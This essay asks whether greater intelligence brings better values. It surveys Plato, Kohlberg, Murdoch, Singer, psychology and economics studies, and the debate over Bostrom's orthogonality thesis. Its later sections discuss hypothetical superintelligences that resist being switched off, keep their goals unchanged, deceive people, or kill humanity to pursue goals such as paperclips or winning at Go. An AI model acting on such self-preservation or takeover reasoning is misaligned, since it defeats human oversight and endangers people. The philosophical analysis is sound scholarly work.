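The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) gave his 1970 essay "Education for Justice" the subtitle "A Modern Statement of the Platonic View." In it he says that virtue is one thing, justice, and that it consists in philosophical knowledge of the good. He also accepts Socrates' conclusion that "he who knows the good chooses the good."

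Kohlberg built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. As Snarey and Samuelson (2014) explain, Piaget thought that organized mental structures govern what a child thinks and does, and that they change in a fixed order as the child deals with the world. Kohlberg looked for a similar order in moral thinking by telling people stories and asking what was right. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist is charging ten times what it costs him to make the only drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and Kohlberg asked whether he should steal the drug.

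Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their answers. For example, people at all six stages could say that Heinz should steal the drug:

| Stage | What matters at this stage | A possible reason for stealing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He'll get into trouble if he lets her die |
| 2 | Getting what one wants | He needs her to look after the children |
| 3 | Being a good person in others' eyes | Any decent husband would do it |
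| 4 | Law and duty | He vowed to care for her, though he must pay the druggist back |
| 5 | Rules people could agree to | Nobody would agree to a law that put profit above a life |
| 6 | Universal principles | A life outweighs property, whoever's life it is |

Kohlberg and his colleagues interviewed 58 boys repeatedly over twenty years. They reported in 1983 that the boys moved up one stage at a time and rarely went back. Hardly anyone reached stage 6, so the researchers stopped scoring it.

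Kohlberg thought that intelligence limits how high a stage of moral reasoning a person can reach, because people who can't reason abstractly can't follow an argument about what everyone could agree to. But he estimated in 1975 that only about a tenth of adults capable of abstract reasoning were at stage 5 or 6. So he revived the idea that virtue is knowledge without claiming that clever people usually acquire that knowledge.

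In the same article Kohlberg described an experiment that gave students a chance to cheat. About 70% of those at the two lowest stages cheated, compared with 55% at the middle stages and 15% of those who showed some principled thinking. He conceded that people can reason from principles and not live up to them, a retreat from what he had said in 1970.

The dissertation *Socratic Moral Education* argues that Kohlberg misread Plato. Kohlberg adopted the method of the *Meno*, in which a teacher asks questions until the pupil works out the answer, but rejected the programme of education in the *Republic*, which trains character before argument. If Plato was right about this order, teenagers who discuss the Heinz dilemma in class might learn to argue at stage 5 without behaving any better.

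Others doubt that the highest stages are the best. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had studied boys and undervalued care for particular people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* treats their disagreement as a conflict between an ethics of justice and one of benevolence. If Gilligan is right, someone at stage 5 is good at one kind of moral thinking but may be poor at another.

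### Murdoch and loving attention

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) also went back to Plato in *The Sovereignty of Good*, published in the same year as Kohlberg's essay. According to the Cambridge study *Iris Murdoch*, most moral philosophers in Britain and America were then subjectivists, and she opposed them by drawing on Plato and the French philosopher Simone Weil, among others. But she didn't think that goodness requires much reasoning. Socrates told his jury that the unexamined life is not worth living (*Apology* 38a). Murdoch says philosophers have forgotten the fact that "an unexamined life can be virtuous".

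Murdoch imagines a woman who always treats her son's wife politely but thinks she is vulgar and noisy. The woman begins to suspect that she herself is being snobbish and jealous. She looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as simple and spontaneous. To rule out any change in how the woman behaves, Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died. Murdoch thinks the woman has still become a better person, because she now sees her daughter-in-law justly.

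Murdoch borrows Weil's word *attention* for this patient and loving way of looking. She thinks self-absorption is what usually prevents it. Beauty can help, as in an example that UnHerd (2019) retells. Murdoch is brooding about some damage to her prestige when she sees a kestrel hovering outside the window. For a moment she thinks only about the bird, and when she goes back to her grievance it seems less important. She calls this *unselfing*.

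Murdoch's account explains more clearly than Diotima's how beauty might improve someone. But Murdoch can't learn from watching the kestrel how to treat the person who damaged her prestige, and a man could go birdwatching every weekend to avoid looking after his children.

Murdoch writes, "If I attend properly I will have no choices", because she thinks that someone who sees a situation clearly will simply do what it requires. In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, Kieran Setiya interprets her as a radical internalist. Her claim resembles Socrates' view that nothing can overpower knowledge. But it is plausible only if the attention is already loving, since a con artist also studies people carefully. Murdoch gives no reason to think that intelligent people are more loving.

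UnHerd also complains that Murdoch's moral vision is too close to the concerns of academics in north Oxford. Her examples do involve people who know one another, and it is hard to pay loving attention to large numbers of strangers.

### Singer's escalator

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoning can extend our concern to strangers. Singer (1981), in *The expanding circle*, says that "reason can master our genes". In his account, altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's own community, and reasoning widened it roughly as follows:

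1. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another.
2. "It benefits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that any member of the group could accept.
3. Once they are used to reasons of this kind, they can ask why only members of the group should count. Seen impartially, their own group is one among many.
4. So they come to care about other groups, and eventually about any animal that can suffer.

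Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it for their own purposes may end up somewhere they never meant to go.

Step 1 applies only to people who need others to agree with them. A dictator with a loyal army can take what he wants without giving reasons. Step 3 has a different gap, because someone can consistently believe that everybody, in every group, should put their own family first. Hume would add that even someone who accepts the whole argument might not care enough to act on it. Singer himself says that our ability to reason makes moral progress *possible*, which could be true even if many clever people made none.

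### Pinker and the rise in test scores

In *A History of Violence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) says that violence, including war, slavery, torture and cruelty to children and animals, has declined dramatically all over the world. He attributes the decline to several causes, including stronger governments, trade and reason, and credits Singer with the image of the escalator. The summary of Pinker's *Taming the devil within us* (2011) states more boldly that we are getting smarter and that the world is becoming more peaceful as a result.

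Average scores on intelligence tests have risen, a trend called the *Flynn effect* after the social scientist James Flynn. In *Are we becoming morally smarter?*, the science writer Michael Shermer puts the rise at about three points per decade since the early twentieth century. At that rate, an average score today would have counted as about 130 a century ago.

Pinker suggested that there might be a "moral Flynn effect" too, though he said only that the idea was "not crazy". Shermer endorses the idea more firmly in his article for the magazine Reason. He argues that people who learn to group dogs and rabbits together as mammals also become better at recognizing what they share with people of other races.

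The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Test scores were rising during the decades that included both world wars, and murder had become much rarer in western Europe long before intelligence tests existed. Pinker can explain both facts by the other causes he proposes. But two trends in the same period are weak evidence that one caused the other. People also grew taller during the twentieth century, but that doesn't suggest height made them kinder. Pinker, like Condorcet, is also writing about whole societies. To find out whether more intelligent people behave better, we have to compare individuals.

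### Four effects intelligence might have

Suppose the owner of a small factory is about to pour some solvent into a river. Greater intelligence could affect what he does in at least four ways:

- He might foresee that the solvent will get into his own well.
- He might realize that his neighbours will find out and stop dealing with him, and that he does better when everyone keeps the river clean.
- He might see that people downstream matter as much as his own family does.
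- He might think of a better excuse, for example that the river is dirty anyway.

The first two would make him behave better without making him care about anyone else. They would also stop working if he moved away or could hide what he had done. Only the third is the moral improvement that Plato and Singer had in mind, and the fourth makes things worse. Studies that measure only behaviour can easily confuse the first three.

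### Does better moral reasoning go with better conduct?

In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi reviewed the research that compared people's moral reasoning with their delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He concluded that the studies seemed on the whole to support Kohlberg's approach, but that the support needed qualifying in each area.

The most thorough later work, *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, 2018), combined 72 studies of 9,819 people aged 11 to 19, using only official records of crime. The correlation between moral reasoning and delinquency was −0.34, so the two share about 11% of their variation. The correlation was stronger when the young people produced their own arguments (−0.37) than when they chose from a list (−0.26).

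The true correlation is probably weaker, because the paper reports signs that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. It doesn't claim that poor reasoning causes crime. The causation could run the other way, since a boy who has spent a year in custody may have learned to think mainly about who will punish him.

Férriz Romeral and colleagues also mention two meta-analyses, from 2014 and 2015, that covered a wider range of behaviour. Both found a correlation of 0.20 between moral reasoning and conduct. If both follow bell curves, then when two people are picked at random, the better reasoner would behave better about 56 times in 100.

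How much people care about being good doesn't seem to predict their behaviour much better. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies of *moral identity*, or how central being moral is to a person's idea of himself. They found a correlation of 0.22 with moral behaviour and concluded that moral identity predicts action no better than other psychological measures do. So these results don't show what an opponent of Socrates might expect, that people fail to act well because they lack the desire to be good.

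Some researchers think people need Aristotle's practical wisdom, as well as knowledge of what is right, to act well. In *Phronesis and the Knowledge–Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education*, Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues consider whether a lack of it could explain why people often don't do what they know is right. But if practical wisdom includes the disposition to act well, it predicts good conduct by definition.

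All of these figures concern moral reasoning, not intelligence. Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues, in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, found an effect of 0.24 between moral reasoning and academic achievement, in studies of 6,992 people. If we treat this as a correlation, use academic achievement as a rough measure of intelligence, and assume that intelligence affects conduct only through moral reasoning, the correlation between intelligence and good conduct would be 0.24 × 0.20, or about 0.05. The more intelligent of two people would then behave better about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

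### Violent crime among Swedish brothers

The direct relationship between intelligence and crime is stronger than that. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Almost all Swedish men took an army intelligence test at about eighteen, scored from 1 to 9. The researchers compared the scores with court records up to 2009. Among the brothers in the study, men convicted of violence averaged 3.8, and the others averaged 5.2.

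Poor families might produce both low scores and violent sons. When the researchers allowed for family income, single mothers and the size of the town, the coefficient for intelligence hardly changed, going from −0.19 to −0.18. But it fell to −0.10 when they compared full brothers with each other. This table shows roughly what the two coefficients mean, supposing that a man with a score of 5 has a 6% chance of a conviction:

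| Test score | Chance of a conviction, comparing unrelated men (−0.19) | Chance of a conviction, comparing full brothers (−0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 7 | 3% | 4% |

Random errors in the test explain some of the difference between the two columns, because they matter more when we compare people as similar as brothers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that these errors don't explain all of it. Something brothers share, perhaps the way their parents treated them, seems to affect both intelligence scores and violence. Still, about half of the association remains when we compare brothers.

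The remaining half may not be due to intelligence either. Comparing brothers doesn't remove the effect of traits such as impulsiveness, which brothers share to about the same degree as intelligence. The researchers also note that less intelligent offenders may be easier to catch, and may do worse under interrogation and in court. They studied only men and counted only violence, excluding sexual offences, so an accountant's theft of his clients' pensions would not count as wrongdoing.

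This study is mainly evidence about foresight. A man who sees that a punch could lead to prison has a reason not to throw it, whatever he thinks of the person in front of him. We can't tell from the convictions whether the more intelligent men also cared more about their potential victims.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

Economists have done better at separating self-interest from concern for others. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had students play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. So in a single round a player always scores more by defecting, but both score less if both defect than if both cooperate.

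The students played repeated rounds with each partner. After each round, the chance of another was three in four in one version of the game and one in two in another, so games lasted an average of four rounds in the first version and two in the second. The table gives a player's average total against two kinds of partner. "Cooperate" here means cooperating until the partner defects, and defecting from then on.

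| Average length | Strategy | Against a partner who does the same as "cooperate" | Against a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds | Cooperate | 192 | 87 |
| 4 rounds | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 2 rounds | Cooperate | 96 | 37 |
| 2 rounds | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

In the longer game, a player who starts by cooperating could gain 67 points and risks only 13, so cooperating is worth trying even if the chance that the partner will cooperate is just one in six. In the shorter game the possible gain is 21 points, so the chance needs to be nearly two in five.

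The researchers gave the students an intelligence test and, without telling them why, put high and low scorers into separate sessions. At first both groups cooperated equally often in the longer game. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80–90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. The experiments, which included several other games and groupings, involved 792 students.

More generous motives don't seem to explain this. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the game was likely to end soon, high scorers, too, mostly stopped cooperating, except in one unusual session. Proto and colleagues found that low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 extra points immediately but lost them far more later. High scorers were,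 if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected.

*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), a replication of a later study by the same group, supports this interpretation. It had enough players for a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Intelligence again had no detectable relationship with cooperating in the first round. More intelligent players were more likely to base their cooperation on what their partner did, and they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

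Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found more cooperation overall in groups of mixed intelligence than in groups separated by intelligence. The less intelligent players earned more in mixed groups and the more intelligent earned less, so in this game the more intelligent players weren't exploiting the others.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that more intelligent players behaved less well when players were told about one another's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because they trusted less able partners less. In another game, where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes but preferred different ones, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they wanted.

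There is some evidence of less selfish cooperation. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues, in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. The game was played only once, so the second player had no selfish reason to return anything. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't. This looks like fairness that depends on how the other person has behaved.

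### Ethics professors

If reasoning about morality makes people better, the effect should be visible in people who do it for a living. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed nearly 600 American professors, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, among other things. They checked some answers against records and sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, to see who replied.

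Schwitzgebel and Rust reported in 2014 that ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other fields. About six in ten professors in each group answered emails that appeared to come from students. In the starkest result, about 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, which was not reliably different from the 45% of non-philosophers. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that ethics books borrowed mainly by specialists were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

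Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, but they reported eating less meat.

These surveys compare people who are nearly all intelligent, so they test the effect of moral reflection more than that of intelligence. The accuracy of many answers depends on the professors' honesty. Ethicists may also have started out worse than their colleagues and improved, if people take up ethics because they find it hard to be good. Socrates would say that none of the ethicists had the knowledge he meant. But they have spent years examining arguments about right and wrong, and if that is not enough to gain this knowledge, it is hard to say how much reasoning would be.

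An experiment reported in 2020 by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer gave a more encouraging result. Of 1,143 students in large philosophy classes, some discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others discussed one on giving to charity. Campus dining card records showed that meat fell from 52% to 45% of purchases in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, because the researchers decided which article each student discussed. But the students could also watch a video about the subject, so the arguments may not account for the whole change, and the purchases covered only a short period.

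The studies of professors and students are the most direct evidence about the third effect, wider concern. An argument can change what some people do, at least for a while, but spending a career on such arguments doesn't seem to make people noticeably morally better than their colleagues.

### Do clever people make better excuses?

People who break rules often make excuses to themselves, such as that the victim deserved it or that everyone does it. Psychologists call this *moral disengagement*. *Moral disengagement and crime in adult prison population*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.26 between moral disengagement and crime. This correlation suggests excuses matter, but not that intelligent people are better at making them.

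The best-known evidence for that comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who published an experiment with 1,111 Americans in 2017. They showed some of them these results from an imaginary test of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Many people see that 223 users got better and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were less likely to make this mistake.

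Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. People whose political side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side it went against. The gap was 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them. Kahan concluded that people who were good with numbers used their skill selectively, working through the figures only when their first impression was unwelcome.

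Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the difference between the two groups. In 2020 Paul Connor and colleagues ran a modified version of the experiment with 746 western Europeans, using questions about immigration. They found political bias, but it wasn't greater among people who were good with numbers. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand used a large probability sample of Americans in 2023 and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

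It can also be reasonable to check unwelcome figures more carefully. A chemist whose thermometer shows water boiling at 50°C should check the thermometer before revising her beliefs. So Kahan's results may partly reflect people using what they already thought they knew.

It is therefore uncertain whether intelligence makes people more biased, but the later studies don't show that it protects them from bias either. These studies test Kant's suspicion only indirectly, because they concern politics and nobody in them had done anything wrong.

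### Why other minds might be different

This evidence gives some support to the weak form of the claim for human beings, mostly because intelligent people foresee trouble and cooperate when it benefits them. Whether the same would be true of other minds depends on what else the people in these studies have in common. Nearly all of them feel some sympathy, needed other people to survive childhood, and grew up with adults who scolded them for hurting others.

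Frisell and colleagues mention a possible exception. Some studies in clinical settings suggest that among people with psychopathic personalities, who feel little sympathy or guilt, the more intelligent may be *more* prone to violence. That resembles Plato's view that sharp sight makes a bad man more harmful. Suppose that 5% of a population is like this, and that people offend at the following rates, which are invented:

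| | Less intelligent | More intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary sympathy (95%) | 10% | 4% |
| People with almost none (5%) | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone | 10.5% | 5.8% |

The bottom row correctly shows that more intelligent people offend less, but only because most human beings belong in the top row. A researcher who used the bottom row to predict the behaviour of a mind without sympathy would be badly wrong.

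The experiments on cooperation depend on a different shared condition, which is that the students had similar power. Each could punish a partner who defected by defecting in turn. In the longer game, a player who couldn't be punished would get 50 points a round by always defecting against a partner who kept cooperating, and only 48 by cooperating. An intelligent player who cared only about points would therefore defect.

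Singer's argument is more promising for nonhuman minds, because it relies on reasoning rather than on sympathy or fear of punishment. If it is sound, anyone who reasons far enough should see that their own interests are not special. But a mind that never had to justify itself to anybody might have no reason to start thinking this way. Even people who do, and who already have ordinary sympathy, seem to improve morally only a little.

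## The argument about superintelligence since 2010

A *superintelligence* would be a mind that greatly exceeds human beings in almost every kind of thinking. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what such a mind would value, and pointed out that Hume and Kant lead us to expect different things. On a Humean view, a system can be extremely intelligent and have any values whatever, so the people who build it need to choose its values carefully. On a Kantian view, being rational rules some values out. The builders would then have less control over what a superintelligence wanted, but it might want better things than they do. (Kant himself was less hopeful, since he thought that a being could reason perfectly about means and never suspect that there was a moral law.)

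An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) defends the Humean expectation. People might build superintelligences to make paperclips, fight wars, win at chess or comfort the lonely, and it would be surprising if they all came to want the same things. The article adds that Kantian convergence would apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be very good at manipulating its surroundings without having these.

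### What Bostrom claimed

Nick Bostrom turned the Humean expectation into the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. So a brilliant mind and a dim one could both, at least in theory, want almost anything.

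Nick Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

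People often read more into the thesis than this. Bostrom does not claim:

- That intelligent machines will probably have bad goals. The thesis is about which combinations are possible.
- That it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal its builders chose.
- That nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Whatever it wanted, it would probably try to survive and to keep its goals unchanged, because both would usually help it to get what it wanted.
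- That Hume was right about motivation. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a mind might have some stronger desire that always wins, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.
- That a mind with a strange goal would be fully rational.

Bostrom illustrates the last point with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony when it comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom says that whether Parfit is right doesn't matter for his purposes, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

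Bostrom's focus on planning makes his thesis easier to defend, but Plato could accept most of it. The clever rogue of the *Republic* sees keenly but pursues bad ends, and Plato never said that he planned poorly. Plato would deny only that such a man is wise. Bostrom focuses on planning because it determines how much a machine can do to us, whether or not we call the machine wise.

### Armstrong's argument for the thesis

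Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, thinks the thesis is false if we take it literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, therefore defends a narrower version. It says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals aren't too complex to use and don't refer to the agent's intelligence. His main argument runs:

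1. Mathematicians have described an ideal agent, called AIXI, that pursues whatever reward one specifies about as well as anything could.
2. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so it can't exist. But we can imagine giving it the task of designing a machine that *could* exist and that would serve the same goal.
3. With unlimited intelligence, it would find the best possible design.
4. So an efficient machine with that goal is possible, even though its imaginary designer isn't.

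Anyone who denies the conclusion has to say that step 3 fails for some goal. According to Armstrong, they would also have to believe that a society that spent a million years trying to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail, that no course of training or evolution could produce one, and that even a rich and determined human society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself. He finds the last of these especially hard to believe, given what we know about human beings.

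A believer in convergence could still insist that step 3 fails for wicked goals. The argument doesn't refute him, but it makes his position look expensive. Armstrong's point about *oracles*, machines that only answer questions accurately, makes it more expensive still. Suppose an oracle predicts what three uses of a factory would achieve in a year:

| Use of the factory | Patients cured | Paperclips made | Competitors ruined |
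|---|---|---|---|
| Making medicines | 9,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Making office supplies | 0 | 80 million | 2 |
| Forging invoices | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Anyone could connect the oracle to a simple program that picks the plan with the largest number in one of the columns and carries it out. The oracle's accuracy doesn't depend on which column the program uses. The combined system would act as a wicked mind would, though a defender can say that it isn't a single wicked mind.

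Armstrong also asks why designers with bad goals wouldn't foresee convergence and prevent it. If machines do end up with goals their designers didn't intend, he sees no reason to expect those goals to be the same. He admits that he hasn't proved the thesis for machines that people could actually build. For those, he claims only that we can infer very little about a machine's goals from its high intelligence.

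### The moral realist's case

The online essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's example to argue the opposite. If the man thought clearly enough, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and he would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Similarly, a mind millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing.

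Bostrom's followers say that the machine might only get better at reaching its goals. The essay answers that this skill is part of a general ability to reason, so we should expect a superintelligence to reason well about morality, just as we would expect it to reason well about black holes. It would also have to learn mathematics, and if it can discover truths about numbers, which nobody can see or touch, it could discover moral truths too. The essay accepts that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker, but says we can equally imagine a brilliant creationist, and we still expect a superintelligence to believe in evolution.

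The comparison with mathematics gives more support to the claim that the machine would know moral truths than to the claim that it would act on them, since a mind can discover a new prime number without having to act on the discovery. To connect knowledge with action, the essay points out that people have overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them. But someone who used to condemn harmless people out of disgust, and stops after reflection, probably cares about fairness already, so Hume could say that one of her desires has overridden another.

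The author puts the chance that moral realism is true at 85%, and raises it to 92.5% with a wager. If realism is false, the author argues, nothing matters and we lose nothing by assuming it's true. Raising the probability this way is a mistake. A wager might give us a reason to act as if there were moral truths, but it can't make them more likely to exist, and a machine couldn't discover truths that don't exist. Even with the higher figure, the author thinks the orthogonality thesis is about as likely to be true as false, and warns readers not to be complacent.

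### Aaronson on education

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people better. On that view, knowledge helps those who already share our values, and we should prefer everyone else to stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he credits it with widening sympathy and helping to end slavery.

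Aaronson calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant person can care mostly about heroin, but says it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that far.

The joke has an exact meaning in statistics, where we can treat the correlation between two things as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0 corresponds to 90°, and a perfect correlation to 0°. The correlation between intelligence and good conduct, by way of moral reasoning, is roughly estimated at 0.05, which gives an angle of about 87°. The correlation of 0.20 between moral reasoning and conduct gives about 78°. So "pretty large" seems about right for human beings. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could be true whatever the angle is among existing minds.

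The thesis does not make education pointless either, because schools do much more than raise intelligence. They make children share things, read about other people's troubles and answer to teachers who disapprove of bullying, and nearly all the children arrive with some capacity for sympathy. Someone can believe that this improves children without believing that it would improve every possible mind. Plato, who valued education very highly, thought that wide learning combined with a bad upbringing does great harm.

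Aaronson calls the Second World War a huge test of the thesis, because the more moral side attracted the better scientists and thinkers. Yet many of those scientists had fled because Germany persecuted them or their families, so their choice of side is weak evidence about how intelligence affects values. The Allies also included Stalin. Aaronson says most learned Nazis were mediocrities, but Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved badly include the Nobel laureate Philipp Lenard and the gifted mathematician Oswald Teichmüller.

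Aaronson's best point is that, in the usual story, a dangerous machine would have to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive us, yet never use any of it to question its own goal. He says that this is possible but not trivial.

### Could a machine think about its goals?

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed a similar point into an objection. They summarize the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

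1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" changes meaning between the first two lines. A machine that could escape our control would need *general* intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. The second line is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics and to ask whether a goal is worth having. They imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear AI readily suppose that it would realize it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realize that killing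 everyone is bad.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a machine could certainly consider changing its goal. He imagines a paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. It would change in unusual cases where doing so would leave more paperclips, for instance if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer took up conservation.

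The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognize that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the simple goal of making paperclips. Its goal would have been to make them until it found something worthier.

Socrates thought that everyone has a goal of roughly that second kind, so a person who learns more about what is good can change their whole way of life while their deepest desire stays the same. This is why he expected knowledge to improve people. His argument applies to a machine only if the machine's goal leaves room for the discovery that something else is better.

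Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could keep a fixed goal like making paperclips, which his opponents deny. He also says that if objective moral truths exist, the machine might have a standard other than its own goal.

### Three conditions, and a fourth

Häggström thinks that moral realism wouldn't be enough to make a superintelligence good. He says that there must be an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and that learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical that it holds.

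Even together, these conditions would not guarantee that human beings survive. Suppose the true morality requires only that there be as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are probably an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a superintelligence that obeyed this morality would have a reason to use our atoms for something that produces more of it. Häggström mentions a compromise Bostrom once suggested, in which almost the whole universe would go to producing pleasure and human beings would keep the Milky Way.

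*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts that if killing us would be objectively good, then we should be killed. This position is consistent, but most people who hope that a more intelligent machine will be kinder are not hoping for that outcome.

The chance that several conditions all hold can be small even when each is fairly likely. The figures below are only for illustration:

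| Condition | Chance, if the ones above it hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| There are objective moral truths | 65% | 65% |
| Any sufficiently intelligent mind could learn them | 80% | 52% |
| Learning them would make it obey them | 40% | 21% |
| They require it to treat human beings well | 70% | 15% |

Someone who gave each condition a 90% chance would still get only 66%. But 15% isn't the chance that things go well, because people might succeed in giving a machine good goals even if intelligence doesn't supply them.

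The first and third figures are close to results from a large 2020 survey of philosophers. Leonard Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that, among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate. But the share of experts who believe something isn't the probability that it's true. Dung also warns that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. If we cut the third figure to 25% for this reason, the last one falls to 9%.

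### Dung's objections, and the best answer to them

Dung doesn't think that internalism would help even if it were true. Philosophers have long discussed *amoralists*, people who can say correctly what is right and wrong, and might even teach ethics, but feel no motive to act on it. A strict internalist accepts that such people exist but says they aren't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, because they use the word without fully meaning it. So if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply that the machine had never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

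He gives a similar answer to the argument that a superintelligence would reason better about morality because it would reason better about everything. It might give the best answers in the world about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about any of it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, so it is compatible with greater intelligence improving moral reasoning.

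One difficulty is that people do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but knowingly starve for a cause that matters more to them than eating.

A follower of Socrates could better reply that the amoralist might be like the weak-willed man, whom Aristotle compared to a drunk reciting verses he doesn't understand. If the amoralist doesn't fully mean "wrong" when he says it, he hasn't grasped something, and a mind that had grasped everything would not be like him. This reply helps only if greater intelligence would supply the missing understanding. Dung says it wouldn't, because on the internalist's account the amoralist lacks only a connection between his judgements and his motives.

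According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths also have problems with thinking that isn't about morality. If the two kinds of learning do depend on each other, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Railton doesn't say that every superintelligence would be moral, so at most he supports the weak form of the claim, that intelligence tends to improve values.

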